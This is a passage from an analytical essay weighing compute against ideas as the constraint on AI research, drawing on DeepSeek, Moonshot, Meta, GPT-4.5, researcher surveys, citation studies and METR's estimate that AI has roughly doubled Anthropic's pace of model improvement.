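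Liang's estimates suggest that scarcity alone does not make labs efficient. The best Chinese labs were short of chips, yet he estimated that they needed four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and the other to less efficient use of data. According to his interviewer, most Chinese companies copied the design of Meta's Llama models and worked on applications.

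Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval, and that managers directed resources to an idea once it showed promise. Latent attention took a dedicated team several months. An individual researcher at DeepSeek may therefore have had more slack than one at OpenAI, where Mark Chen was turning projects away. If not having to compete for chips made researchers careless, DeepSeek should have suffered from it. But a small team whose members all know each other's work may not need a formal queue.

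By 2026 money had become a problem too. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first outside funding round, then paused a second after alleged remarks by Liang to investors spread online. Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the remarks, so they may not be accurate. In the version Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications between China and the United States to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most delivered in the previous two months. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had access to 20,000 such chips long before, unless High-Flyer used most of them or the estimate was too high.

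Liang reportedly said that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on compute. This looks too pessimistic at the prices used earlier, since training such a model on 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^26 operations and cost about $360 million. But the run would occupy all 20,000 chips for a year, leaving none for experiments or customers. Such a lab could more easily pay for the operations than get enough chips to do them in a reasonable time.

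Momentum Asia's translated transcript of the same meeting complicates his case. Asked how he divides resources between open research problems and more predictable work, Liang said that exploratory research uses very few chips and "what it needs is ideas". DeepSeek's main open problem was continual learning, or getting a model to keep learning after its training ends. The company had many promising ideas, but none had worked yet.

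Liang also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, or preparing high-quality examples for models to learn from. In one answer he blamed the cost of this work, and in another he said the limit was time and neither more money nor more chips would speed it up. If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek was short of ideas for its most ambitious research, chips for its largest models and researchers' time for its data. However, Liang was speaking to investors, who would probably rather hear that a lab needs chips than that nobody knows how to solve its main problem.

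### How far behind an efficient lab remains

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released in April 2026, on 33 trillion tokens, and the model uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its pretraining therefore took about three times as many operations as V3's. The lab adopted Muon, the optimizer that began in a public speedrun, and redesigned how the model handles long texts. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per new token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10 percent of the memory for earlier text.

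Estimates of how far this left DeepSeek behind vary. In its own report, DeepSeek put the gap on reasoning tests at about three to six months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put it at about eight months overall, and Liang reportedly told investors it was 12 to 18 months.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. V4-Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics competition, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI, an American agency, chose its tests before seeing the results, which is reassuring, but it may not be neutral about a Chinese competitor. GPT-5.5 led by 460 points on CAISI's scale, where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a typical task, GPT-5.5 would solve it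 about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. DeepSeek's efficiency had made a model of last year's quality cheaper, but it had not produced one as good as this year's best.

The reported gap of 12 to 18 months is surprisingly small if compute is as important as Sholto Douglas thought. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek achieved its results with about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power. With Douglas's exponent of 0.7, DeepSeek would do research about an eighth as fast as the leaders. In the three years since it was founded in 2023, it would have made less than five months' worth of their progress and fallen more than two and a half years behind.

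Compute may therefore matter less than Douglas guessed, or DeepSeek may have exceptionally good researchers. But DeepSeek could also use published methods, and it knew from OpenAI's success that reasoning models worked. A lab that already knows which of 200 ideas works can skip most of the experiments needed to find out, so its small budget is a poor guide to what the first lab needed.

### Moonshot and the chip rules

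Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that adapted Muon to larger models, has also stayed close to the frontier. In November 2025, CAISI judged its Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, approached the performance of the leading American models despite Moonshot's limited computing resources, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026).

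The dispute in Yu's title concerns two less flattering explanations for that success. Critics alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips and had improperly extracted abilities from American models. The second practice is a form of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lab that distils a rival's model benefits from the rival's compute, so its own chip count understates the compute needed to create its model. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

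K3's success then made Moonshot's compute shortage worse. Within days of releasing the model, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve them, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Moonshot wanted its next model, K4, to be much larger and was seeking more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for it, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*. This suggests that the company had not found a way around its need for chips.

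On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for data centres abroad that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

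This is some of the better evidence that compute limits a lab's progress, because a government is restricting the chips for reasons unrelated to how well Moonshot's research is going, while the lab's researchers and their ideas stay much the same. With Douglas's exponent, a lab would have to lose about 63 percent of its compute to halve its research speed. A loss that large is believable for a company that relies heavily on foreign data centres, though Moonshot has not published how much of its compute comes from them.

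But the doubling is a forecast from anonymous sources, and release dates depend on more than research. Moonshot could have all the methods it needs for K4 and still lack the chips for the final run. The delay would then show only that building a large model takes compute, which hardly anybody disputes. On Moonshot's old schedule, the next major release would come around January 2027, so the forecast can soon be checked.

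The result will be harder to interpret because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation at the same time. The Chinese lab Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for delaying the model and that the new chip rules could push its release into 2027.

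In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, Z.ai found a more efficient method while short of compute, though its flagship model was still late.

Chinese labs can replace some of the lost chips with Huawei's. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that adapting models to Chinese chips takes a lot of engineering work, and that the most advanced training still relied largely on Nvidia hardware outside China. A chip shortage can therefore also take researchers' time away from testing ideas, because they have to rewrite software.

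### What GPT-4.5 got for its compute

OpenAI made the opposite bet with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. It kept roughly the same approach to pretraining and used far more compute, probably about ten times as much as for GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate, the final run used between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours, at least 30 times as many as V3's. OpenAI published test results at launch for GPT-4.5, its older model GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it had released a month earlier:

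| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so the extra compute helped. It got many more facts right, probably because a larger network can store more of its training data. But o3-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason, did far better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI charged developers $150 for a million tokens of GPT-4.5's output and $4.40 for a million of o3-mini's. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025.

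People who think ideas are scarce can reasonably cite this comparison. OpenAI could afford an enormous training run, but for some of the most valuable tasks it gained more from a new method than from scaling up the old one. Members of the GPT-4.5 team said in a company video that data had begun to limit this kind of training more than compute did.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with reasoning models is unfair to pretraining, because reasoning models also start from a pretrained model, and GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. A fair test would apply the same reasoning training to a small base model and a large one, and count the compute for both stages. OpenAI also needed compute for the research that led to reasoning models.

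GPT-4.5 may also have been a poor example of what scale can do. The LessWrong post by gw suggests that OpenAI did not learn how to scale up pretraining until 2026. If so, GPT-4.5's results reflect missing know-how and are weak evidence about the limits of compute.

### Meta buys chips, then people

Meta is the clearest case of a company with plenty of chips and disappointing results. It planned to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said it was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000. When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, developers found them underwhelming. A version of Maverick, the larger model, had come second on a popular ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, but Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the one it released to the public ranked much lower.

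It is tempting to conclude that Meta spent a fortune on training a bad model, but Maverick's final run was small:

| Model | Release | Chip-hours for the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 31 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.8 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 86 to 396 million (estimate) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | about 11 million (estimate) |

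(The estimate for V4-Pro assumes an H100 running at 25 percent of its peak speed.)

Meta's Maverick took slightly less compute to train than DeepSeek's V3, and like V3 it used only some of its parameters for each token. Meta also trained it partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a far larger model that the company announced but did not release. So most of Meta's spending did not give users a better model. The company evidently had enough chips to match DeepSeek, so something else held it back, such as its methods, data or management.

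Meta responded by spending heavily on recruitment. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. Its capital spending for the year, which included data centres for its advertising business, was about $72 billion.

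Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said that its rebuilt training methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This suggests that money can buy ideas, because hiring was the most visible change.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because Maverick was a weak model to begin with and the whole field was becoming about six times as efficient each year, by Ho and colleagues' estimate. A lab that had only kept up with the field would have achieved more than half of Meta's gain on a logarithmic scale. The people Meta hired probably brought some of the new methods with them, which would have helped Meta catch up without adding to what the field knew. Meta was also adding chips and spending more, so hiring may not explain all of the improvement.

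Meta's experience therefore fits the claim that money can move ideas between labs. It would be stronger evidence that money creates ideas if Meta had then discovered something its new employees' former labs didn't have.

### A billion dollars before a product

A few start-ups have raised $1 billion or more before they had anything to sell. They come closest to the thought experiment of a research lab with plenty of money and no customers.

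Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to pursue new ideas. By the following spring, the lab reportedly employed about 20 people and had raised $3 billion, which is about $150 million per employee. By November 2025, it had not released a model or published any research, and its chief executive, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta.

SSI's seventeen months without a visible result are poor evidence either way. It intended to avoid products and had no need to publish, so it may have made discoveries and kept them secret. DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within two years of its founding, but it was improving on methods that others had shown to work. Looking for a new method takes longer and may well fail, even if the researchers have everything they need.

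Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in early 2025, has been more open. It raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. In October it released Tinker, a service that lets researchers adapt existing open models without managing the chips themselves. It also published several research essays, including one about on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model grades every token.

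Other researchers had described on-policy distillation earlier, but DeepSeek's V4 report cites the start-up's essay on it. DeepSeek used the technique for V4, training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming and then using them to teach a single model. The start-up had $2 billion, but it contributed to this frontier model through an essay that any lab could read. The essay clearly explained an existing method, which probably took little of that money.

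Thinking Machines also had trouble keeping its people. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October 2025, and two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. If a start-up's main asset is a handful of people with good ideas, a richer lab can hire them away. Raising $2 billion did not prevent these departures, perhaps because rivals could offer more compute as well as more pay.

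Newer start-ups have had less time to produce results. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026 to develop systems that learn how the physical world works. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, raised a similar amount for Ineffable Intelligence the following month. Both are pursuing methods other than larger language models, so they may eventually test Sutskever's argument better than any lab that follows the leaders. A single failure would be weak evidence, because most research ideas fail, but several successes on budgets of this size would be hard to explain if compute were the main constraint.

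### The poor labs that nobody studies

Scarcity looks productive in cases like DeepSeek partly because poor labs have to be efficient to become famous. Suppose there are 100 poor labs and 10 rich ones, and one in ten of each kind is exceptionally efficient. The 10 efficient poor labs become famous by building good models cheaply, while the other 90 remain obscure. All 10 rich labs are famous regardless of efficiency. Someone who studied only the famous labs would find that every poor one was exceptionally efficient and only one of the rich ones was, even though scarcity had no effect on efficiency.

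China has had plenty of less successful labs. In 2024 Liang expected only two or three of the country's six other large-model start-ups to survive. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, had already folded his model company, Lightyear, into Meituan soon after starting it. People rarely cite such companies when they argue that constraints produce innovation, though many of them also had few chips and good reason to economise.

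A fair study of how resources affect a lab's success would start with every lab founded in a given year and record its chips, money and staff before anyone knew which would succeed. It would also need to account for what the labs learned from each other. DeepSeek and Moonshot have stayed within about a year of the frontier with far less compute than the leaders, while richer labs were showing them which methods worked. If every lab had DeepSeek's budget, no lab would run the larger experiments that DeepSeek has been able to learn from, and progress at the frontier could be much slower than DeepSeek's record suggests.

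## Whether researchers with more compute produce more

Few organisations train large language models, but tens of thousands of researchers publish papers on AI. Comparing researchers gives much larger samples than comparing labs, and it includes people who never became famous. But most of these researchers work with far less compute than even DeepSeek, so the results may not apply to the leading labs.

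### What researchers said they lacked in 2022

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked AI researchers in the United States which resources limited their work. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly in June 2022. The survey predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Of those who completed it, two-thirds worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

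Each person considered the project they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said that talent, skills or specialised knowledge was very or extremely important to its success. Only 52 percent said the same about large amounts of compute, and 51 percent said it about unique data.

These ratings don't show which input was scarce, because even a project waiting for chips needs a skilled researcher. A better question was what people would do first if their budget doubled. About 52 percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

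Researchers had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had revised projects at least sometimes in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute.

In response to a separate question, 43 percent said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but some of them may never have considered a project that was out of reach. One respondent would have loved more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who chooses projects this way rarely runs short of compute, but might do quite different research with more of it.

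The survey respondents who used the most compute worried most about having too little in future. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who like compute-intensive research choose to do it, and then need more. The average answer is therefore a poor guide to what someone at OpenAI lacks. The survey's top category for a respondent's largest project began at 500,000 chip-hours, while the final run of GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million.

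The field has also changed a great deal since the survey. Foundation models are large models that people adapt to many different tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that papers about them rose from 2 percent of those accepted at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. The survey is good evidence that most American AI researchers did not see compute as their main problem in 2022, but it may well be out of date.

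### Imagining more compute, or less

Compute looks more important in other surveys, which have asked about the whole field. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. When asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute, 51.2 percent of respondents expected the pace to at least double.

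That is a large effect, but it assumes unlimited compute. With Sholto Douglas's exponent of 0.7, researchers would need only 2.7 times as much compute to double their speed. Nearly half of the respondents thought no amount of compute would double it, so they must have expected something else to limit progress soon.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains questions about having less. The 738 people who took part had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Some of them imagined that the past had gone differently and estimated how much less AI would have improved:

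| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware prices fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

In the last case, hardware would have ended up four times as expensive as it really was. The gap would have grown gradually, averaging about twofold on a logarithmic scale, so the same spending would have bought roughly half as much compute over the period. Respondents therefore expected to lose more than twice as much progress from halving compute as from halving the number of researchers.

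The answers are not very consistent, though. Half the funding would presumably have paid for about half the researchers and half the compute, so halving funding should have reduced progress at least as much as halving compute alone. But the median answer was 35 percent for funding, compared with 60 percent for compute. The question about algorithms is also of little use here, because researchers and compute produce algorithmic progress together.

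Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked these questions again in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release, in a survey of 2,778 researchers. Respondents again judged that computing costs mattered most, and that researcher effort and algorithms mattered least. But so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the questions.

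Researchers can consistently believe that compute drove the field and that their own group mainly lacked people. A researcher who downloads one of Meta's Llama models benefits from millions of chip-hours without paying for them. Hao and colleagues found that Llama models were the most widely used in foundation model papers, so many authors probably depended on far more compute than they requested.

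### Chips, acceptance and citations

Researchers can compare papers that used different amounts of compute instead of asking for opinions. Hao and colleagues collected 5,889 papers on foundation models accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024, along with 613 that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight. They also surveyed 229 first authors.

The accepted papers typically used four chips, and the median project in the author survey took 123 days. Running four chips for all that time would use about 12,000 chip-hours, costing $24,000 at the earlier price of $2 an hour. By comparison, OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 is about $18 million for each of its roughly 500 researchers.

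Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations. The link was modest when they counted chips and stronger when they measured the chips' combined speed. Rejected papers had used fewer chips on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. In their introduction, they link access to chips with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but their evidence on acceptance comes only from ICLR, the only one that publishes its rejections.

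The data are also incomplete. Only about one paper in six gave the number of chips. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number with what the first author told them, and 46 percent of those authors had used more chips than the paper reported. Some of the extra chips were used for experiments left out of the paper, so published figures tend to understate how much computing power research uses.

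Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) had more complete data in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, of which 5,360 gave both the type and the number of chips. They measured the hardware behind each paper by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed.

Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84 to 90 percent of the hardware but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. At the midpoints of those ranges, papers in the top fifth averaged about 27 times as much hardware and 1.7 times as many citations as other papers. When Chen and colleagues compared papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times the hardware was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher. Adding hardware to their statistical model explained only another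 0.4 percent of the variation.

In another of their models, ten times the hardware was associated with 61 percent more citations. That implies an exponent of about 0.2, far below the 0.7 that Douglas's guess implies for research speed. But the two exponents measure different things, and there are good reasons to think the lower one understates the effect of compute.

Chen and colleagues measured the size of the machine but not how long it ran. Two papers can both report eight chips even if one team used them for an afternoon and the other for three months. Random errors of this kind push an estimated effect towards zero.

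Looking only at accepted papers can also hide an effect. Suppose that half of all submissions contain a good idea, half have large experiments, and the two are unrelated. If reviewers accept any paper that has at least one of these, every accepted paper with small experiments has a good idea, but only half of those with large experiments do. Accepted papers with large experiments would therefore have worse ideas on average, even though the size of the experiments had no effect on the ideas. One of Gelles and colleagues' respondents complained that reviewers often reject papers for limited experiments.

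Rankings also can't show whether the whole field is discovering more. In Chen and colleagues' data, the hardware used for the median paper became about 14 times as fast between 2020 and 2025. If every team's hardware had improved by that factor, no paper's ranking would have changed, however much faster the research had become.

### Universities and companies

Many people worry that university researchers can no longer keep up with companies. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) trace this gap to 2012, when AlexNet, which was trained on graphics chips, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The result surprised even the winners, so other organisations could hardly have prepared for it. Ahmed and Wahed therefore treat it as a natural experiment, in which compute suddenly became more useful for reasons unrelated to who was doing AI research. Large companies then became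 more involved in the field.

However, AlexNet also showed companies that AI could be valuable, so they might have hired more researchers and published more papers even if chips had been equally easy for everyone to get. And the study is about who takes part in research, not how much they discover.

Ten years after AlexNet, Gelles and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and found a smaller gap between universities and industry than expected. University researchers had spent less on compute for their largest project, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in chip-hours used. Some of the universities' chips may have been slower, and many universities own their chips or get discounts, which would lower their spending. University researchers were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they weren't significantly more worried about the future.

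Universities also publish most of the papers. In Hao and colleagues' sample, 611 academic institutions produced 4,851 papers on foundation models and 163 companies produced 1,425. That is an average of about eight papers per academic institution and nine per company, though Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. Chen and colleagues found that papers with authors from industry reported more hardware.

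Counting papers makes companies look less productive than they are, because the leading labs keep many of their methods secret. It also gives a study that tests an existing model the same weight as the invention of a new model. Universities can therefore publish the most papers even if a few companies make most of the important advances.

### Able researchers attract chips

A deeper problem with all the comparisons between papers is that good researchers find it easier to get compute. Suppose compute makes no difference to the output of 100 researchers. Twenty of them are exceptional and make four discoveries each, and the other 80 make one each. A committee that is fairly good at spotting talent gives large amounts of compute to eight of the exceptional researchers and two of the others. Those ten then average 3.4 discoveries and the remaining 90 average 1.4, so comparing the two groups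 would make compute appear to more than double productivity.

Success also brings researchers more compute. A well-cited paper can help them win a grant or a job at a company, which pays for the chips they use for their next paper. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, researchers who used more compute were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving academia. If ambitious people move to companies for the compute, those companies will look productive partly because of whom they attract.

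The bias can also make compute look less useful than it is. A lab that reserves most of its chips for its hardest problems may get few successes from its biggest projects, even if those projects would have had no chance with less compute.

Chen and colleagues tried to control for researchers' ability. In a sample of 2,077 papers, using ten times the hardware was associated with a citation ranking 3.1 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 2.7 points after they adjusted for authors' and institutions' earlier records, along with other factors. This drop of only about an eighth might suggest that ability isn't the main explanation. However, past citations are a crude measure of ability, since even a gifted doctoral student has hardly any.

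### Grants of computing time

Public grants of compute could provide a better test, because the agency that awards them knows who applied and whom it turned down. The largest American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), for which supporters proposed $2.25 billion.

The projects that win these grants can't show by themselves what the compute achieved. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes KnotGym, a Cornell University project in which AI models look at pictures of ropes and try to tie or untie knots. The researchers used the programme's computers to train and compare several approaches, and found that the models did worse as the knots became more complex. They presented the work at a leading conference. But they might have found the chips elsewhere, or done something equally useful without them.

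A fair evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly won a compute grant with those who narrowly missed one. If reviewers score proposals out of 100 and fund those scoring 80 or more, the applicants who scored 79 and 81 are probably about equally able. If the winners then make many more discoveries, the compute is the likely reason. Choosing among the borderline applicants by lottery would be an even better test.

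Evaluators would also have to find out how much compute each group used. Unsuccessful applicants may get chips from another source, which would make the grants look less useful than compute itself. Even the compute provided by the programme is hard to add up. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute* had to convert the speeds of different machines to a common standard, because their published specifications used different levels of numerical precision.

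When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grant funding and 268 chose compute. An agency could let its grant winners choose between compute and the same value in cash, then record how they spent the cash. If most of those who took the cash spent it on staff, compute was probably not their main constraint.

Gelles and colleagues also warn that offering compute to everyone could widen the gap between researchers, because people who already use a lot of it would be the most eager to apply. They may also benefit the most. A programme that measured only the average benefit could miss that a few applicants gained a lot and the rest almost nothing.

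### Crowding into the winning approach

More compute could help each researcher but still harm the field if it drew everyone towards the same ideas. François Chollet complained that language models had done this. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 for signs of such crowding.

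They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, meaning words that are common in that abstract but rare in others. For each year, they counted how many papers featured each word and measured how unequal the counts were, using the Gini coefficient:

G = 2 × (1 × x₁ + 2 × x₂ + … + n × xₙ) ÷ (n × T) − (n + 1) ÷ n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the counts for the n words, from smallest to largest, and T is their total. G is 0 if four words appear in 25 papers each, and 0.40 if they appear in 10, 10, 20 and 60 papers. In the real data, G was roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 percent to more than 55 percent over the same years.

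Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who switched between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 switches, 54 percent ended in AI. Up to half would have ended there even if equal numbers of people had entered and left AI, so the shift toward AI was smaller than the 54 percent figure may suggest. The figures imply that at least 70,000 more switches went into AI than out of it.

Finally, Lu and colleagues treated each noun in regular use as an idea. New nouns multiplied after AlexNet and again after the transformer, but each time the number in use later fell below the curve they had fitted to its growth, more steeply after the transformer. They conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up the variety of ideas that the next one would come from.

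New nouns are a doubtful measure of new ideas. DeepMind's discovery that labs should train smaller models on more text was worth a great deal of compute, but researchers could describe it without any new nouns. Three breakthroughs are also too few to show that a narrower field takes longer to produce the next one. The historical part of the argument is stronger, since neural networks were themselves a minority interest for decades before they took over the field.

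Lu and colleagues can't tell whether money or success caused the crowding. Their model of who moves into AI includes researchers' experience and publication records, but not their funding or compute. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, points out that computing capacity, investment and commercial demand all grew during the same period.

Some signs suggest that money alone was not enough to narrow attention. Companies began buying AI start-ups and spending more on AI research soon after 2012, but attention did not narrow until 2017. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology after a new kind of microscopy and after AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Investors have put far less money into that field than into language models.

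But success attracts money, which then pays for jobs and chips in the successful field, so the effects of success and money are very hard to separate while both are growing. A sharp fall in investment would be more informative. If researchers then returned to other subjects while transformers were still the best method available, money had probably been keeping them on transformers.

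## What changes when AI systems do much of the research work

AI agents that write code and run experiments give a lab far more research labour without new staff, which makes them a useful test of what limits research. If a lab's research labour multiplies while its chips stay the same, and progress barely speeds up, then compute was limiting research.

Real labs don't run this test cleanly, because they keep buying chips while their agents improve. AI may also supply plenty of programming labor without supplying good ideas about what to try. If so, a shortage of ideas could explain a disappointing result as easily as a shortage of compute could.

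### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which studied Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

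METR based the estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The drop may mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

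The public would have had trouble seeing the acceleration because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

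METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge whether compute or ideas limit Anthropic's research. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

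### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better methods had to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose they had previously accounted for a share s of progress on a logarithmic scale. To double the total, they would have to improve

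1 + 1 ÷ s

times as fast as before. This is 3 if methods had supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra likewise suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their methods. If labour and research compute have equal weights and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in discoveries, so doubling or tripling discoveries takes about four to nine times as much labour. Faster discovery uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of acceleration, Cotra puts the present gain at perhaps tenfold.

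A tenfold gain in this sense would be as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. It would help more than having ten times the staff, because a larger staff would spend some of their time coordinating and repeating one another's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity as how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI.

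Cotra's answer depends heavily on the weights given to labour and compute. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour. Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini implies an exponent of only 0.3, in which case the same speedup would take 10 to 39 times the labour. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5 and their weights are equal, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so a threefold increase would be impossible. If METR is right and Anthropic's research compute grew no faster than before, researchers and compute can't be such strong complements.

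Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, close to Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of this. In an early-2025 trial by METR, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

Kwa (2026), also of METR, started with the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

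8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

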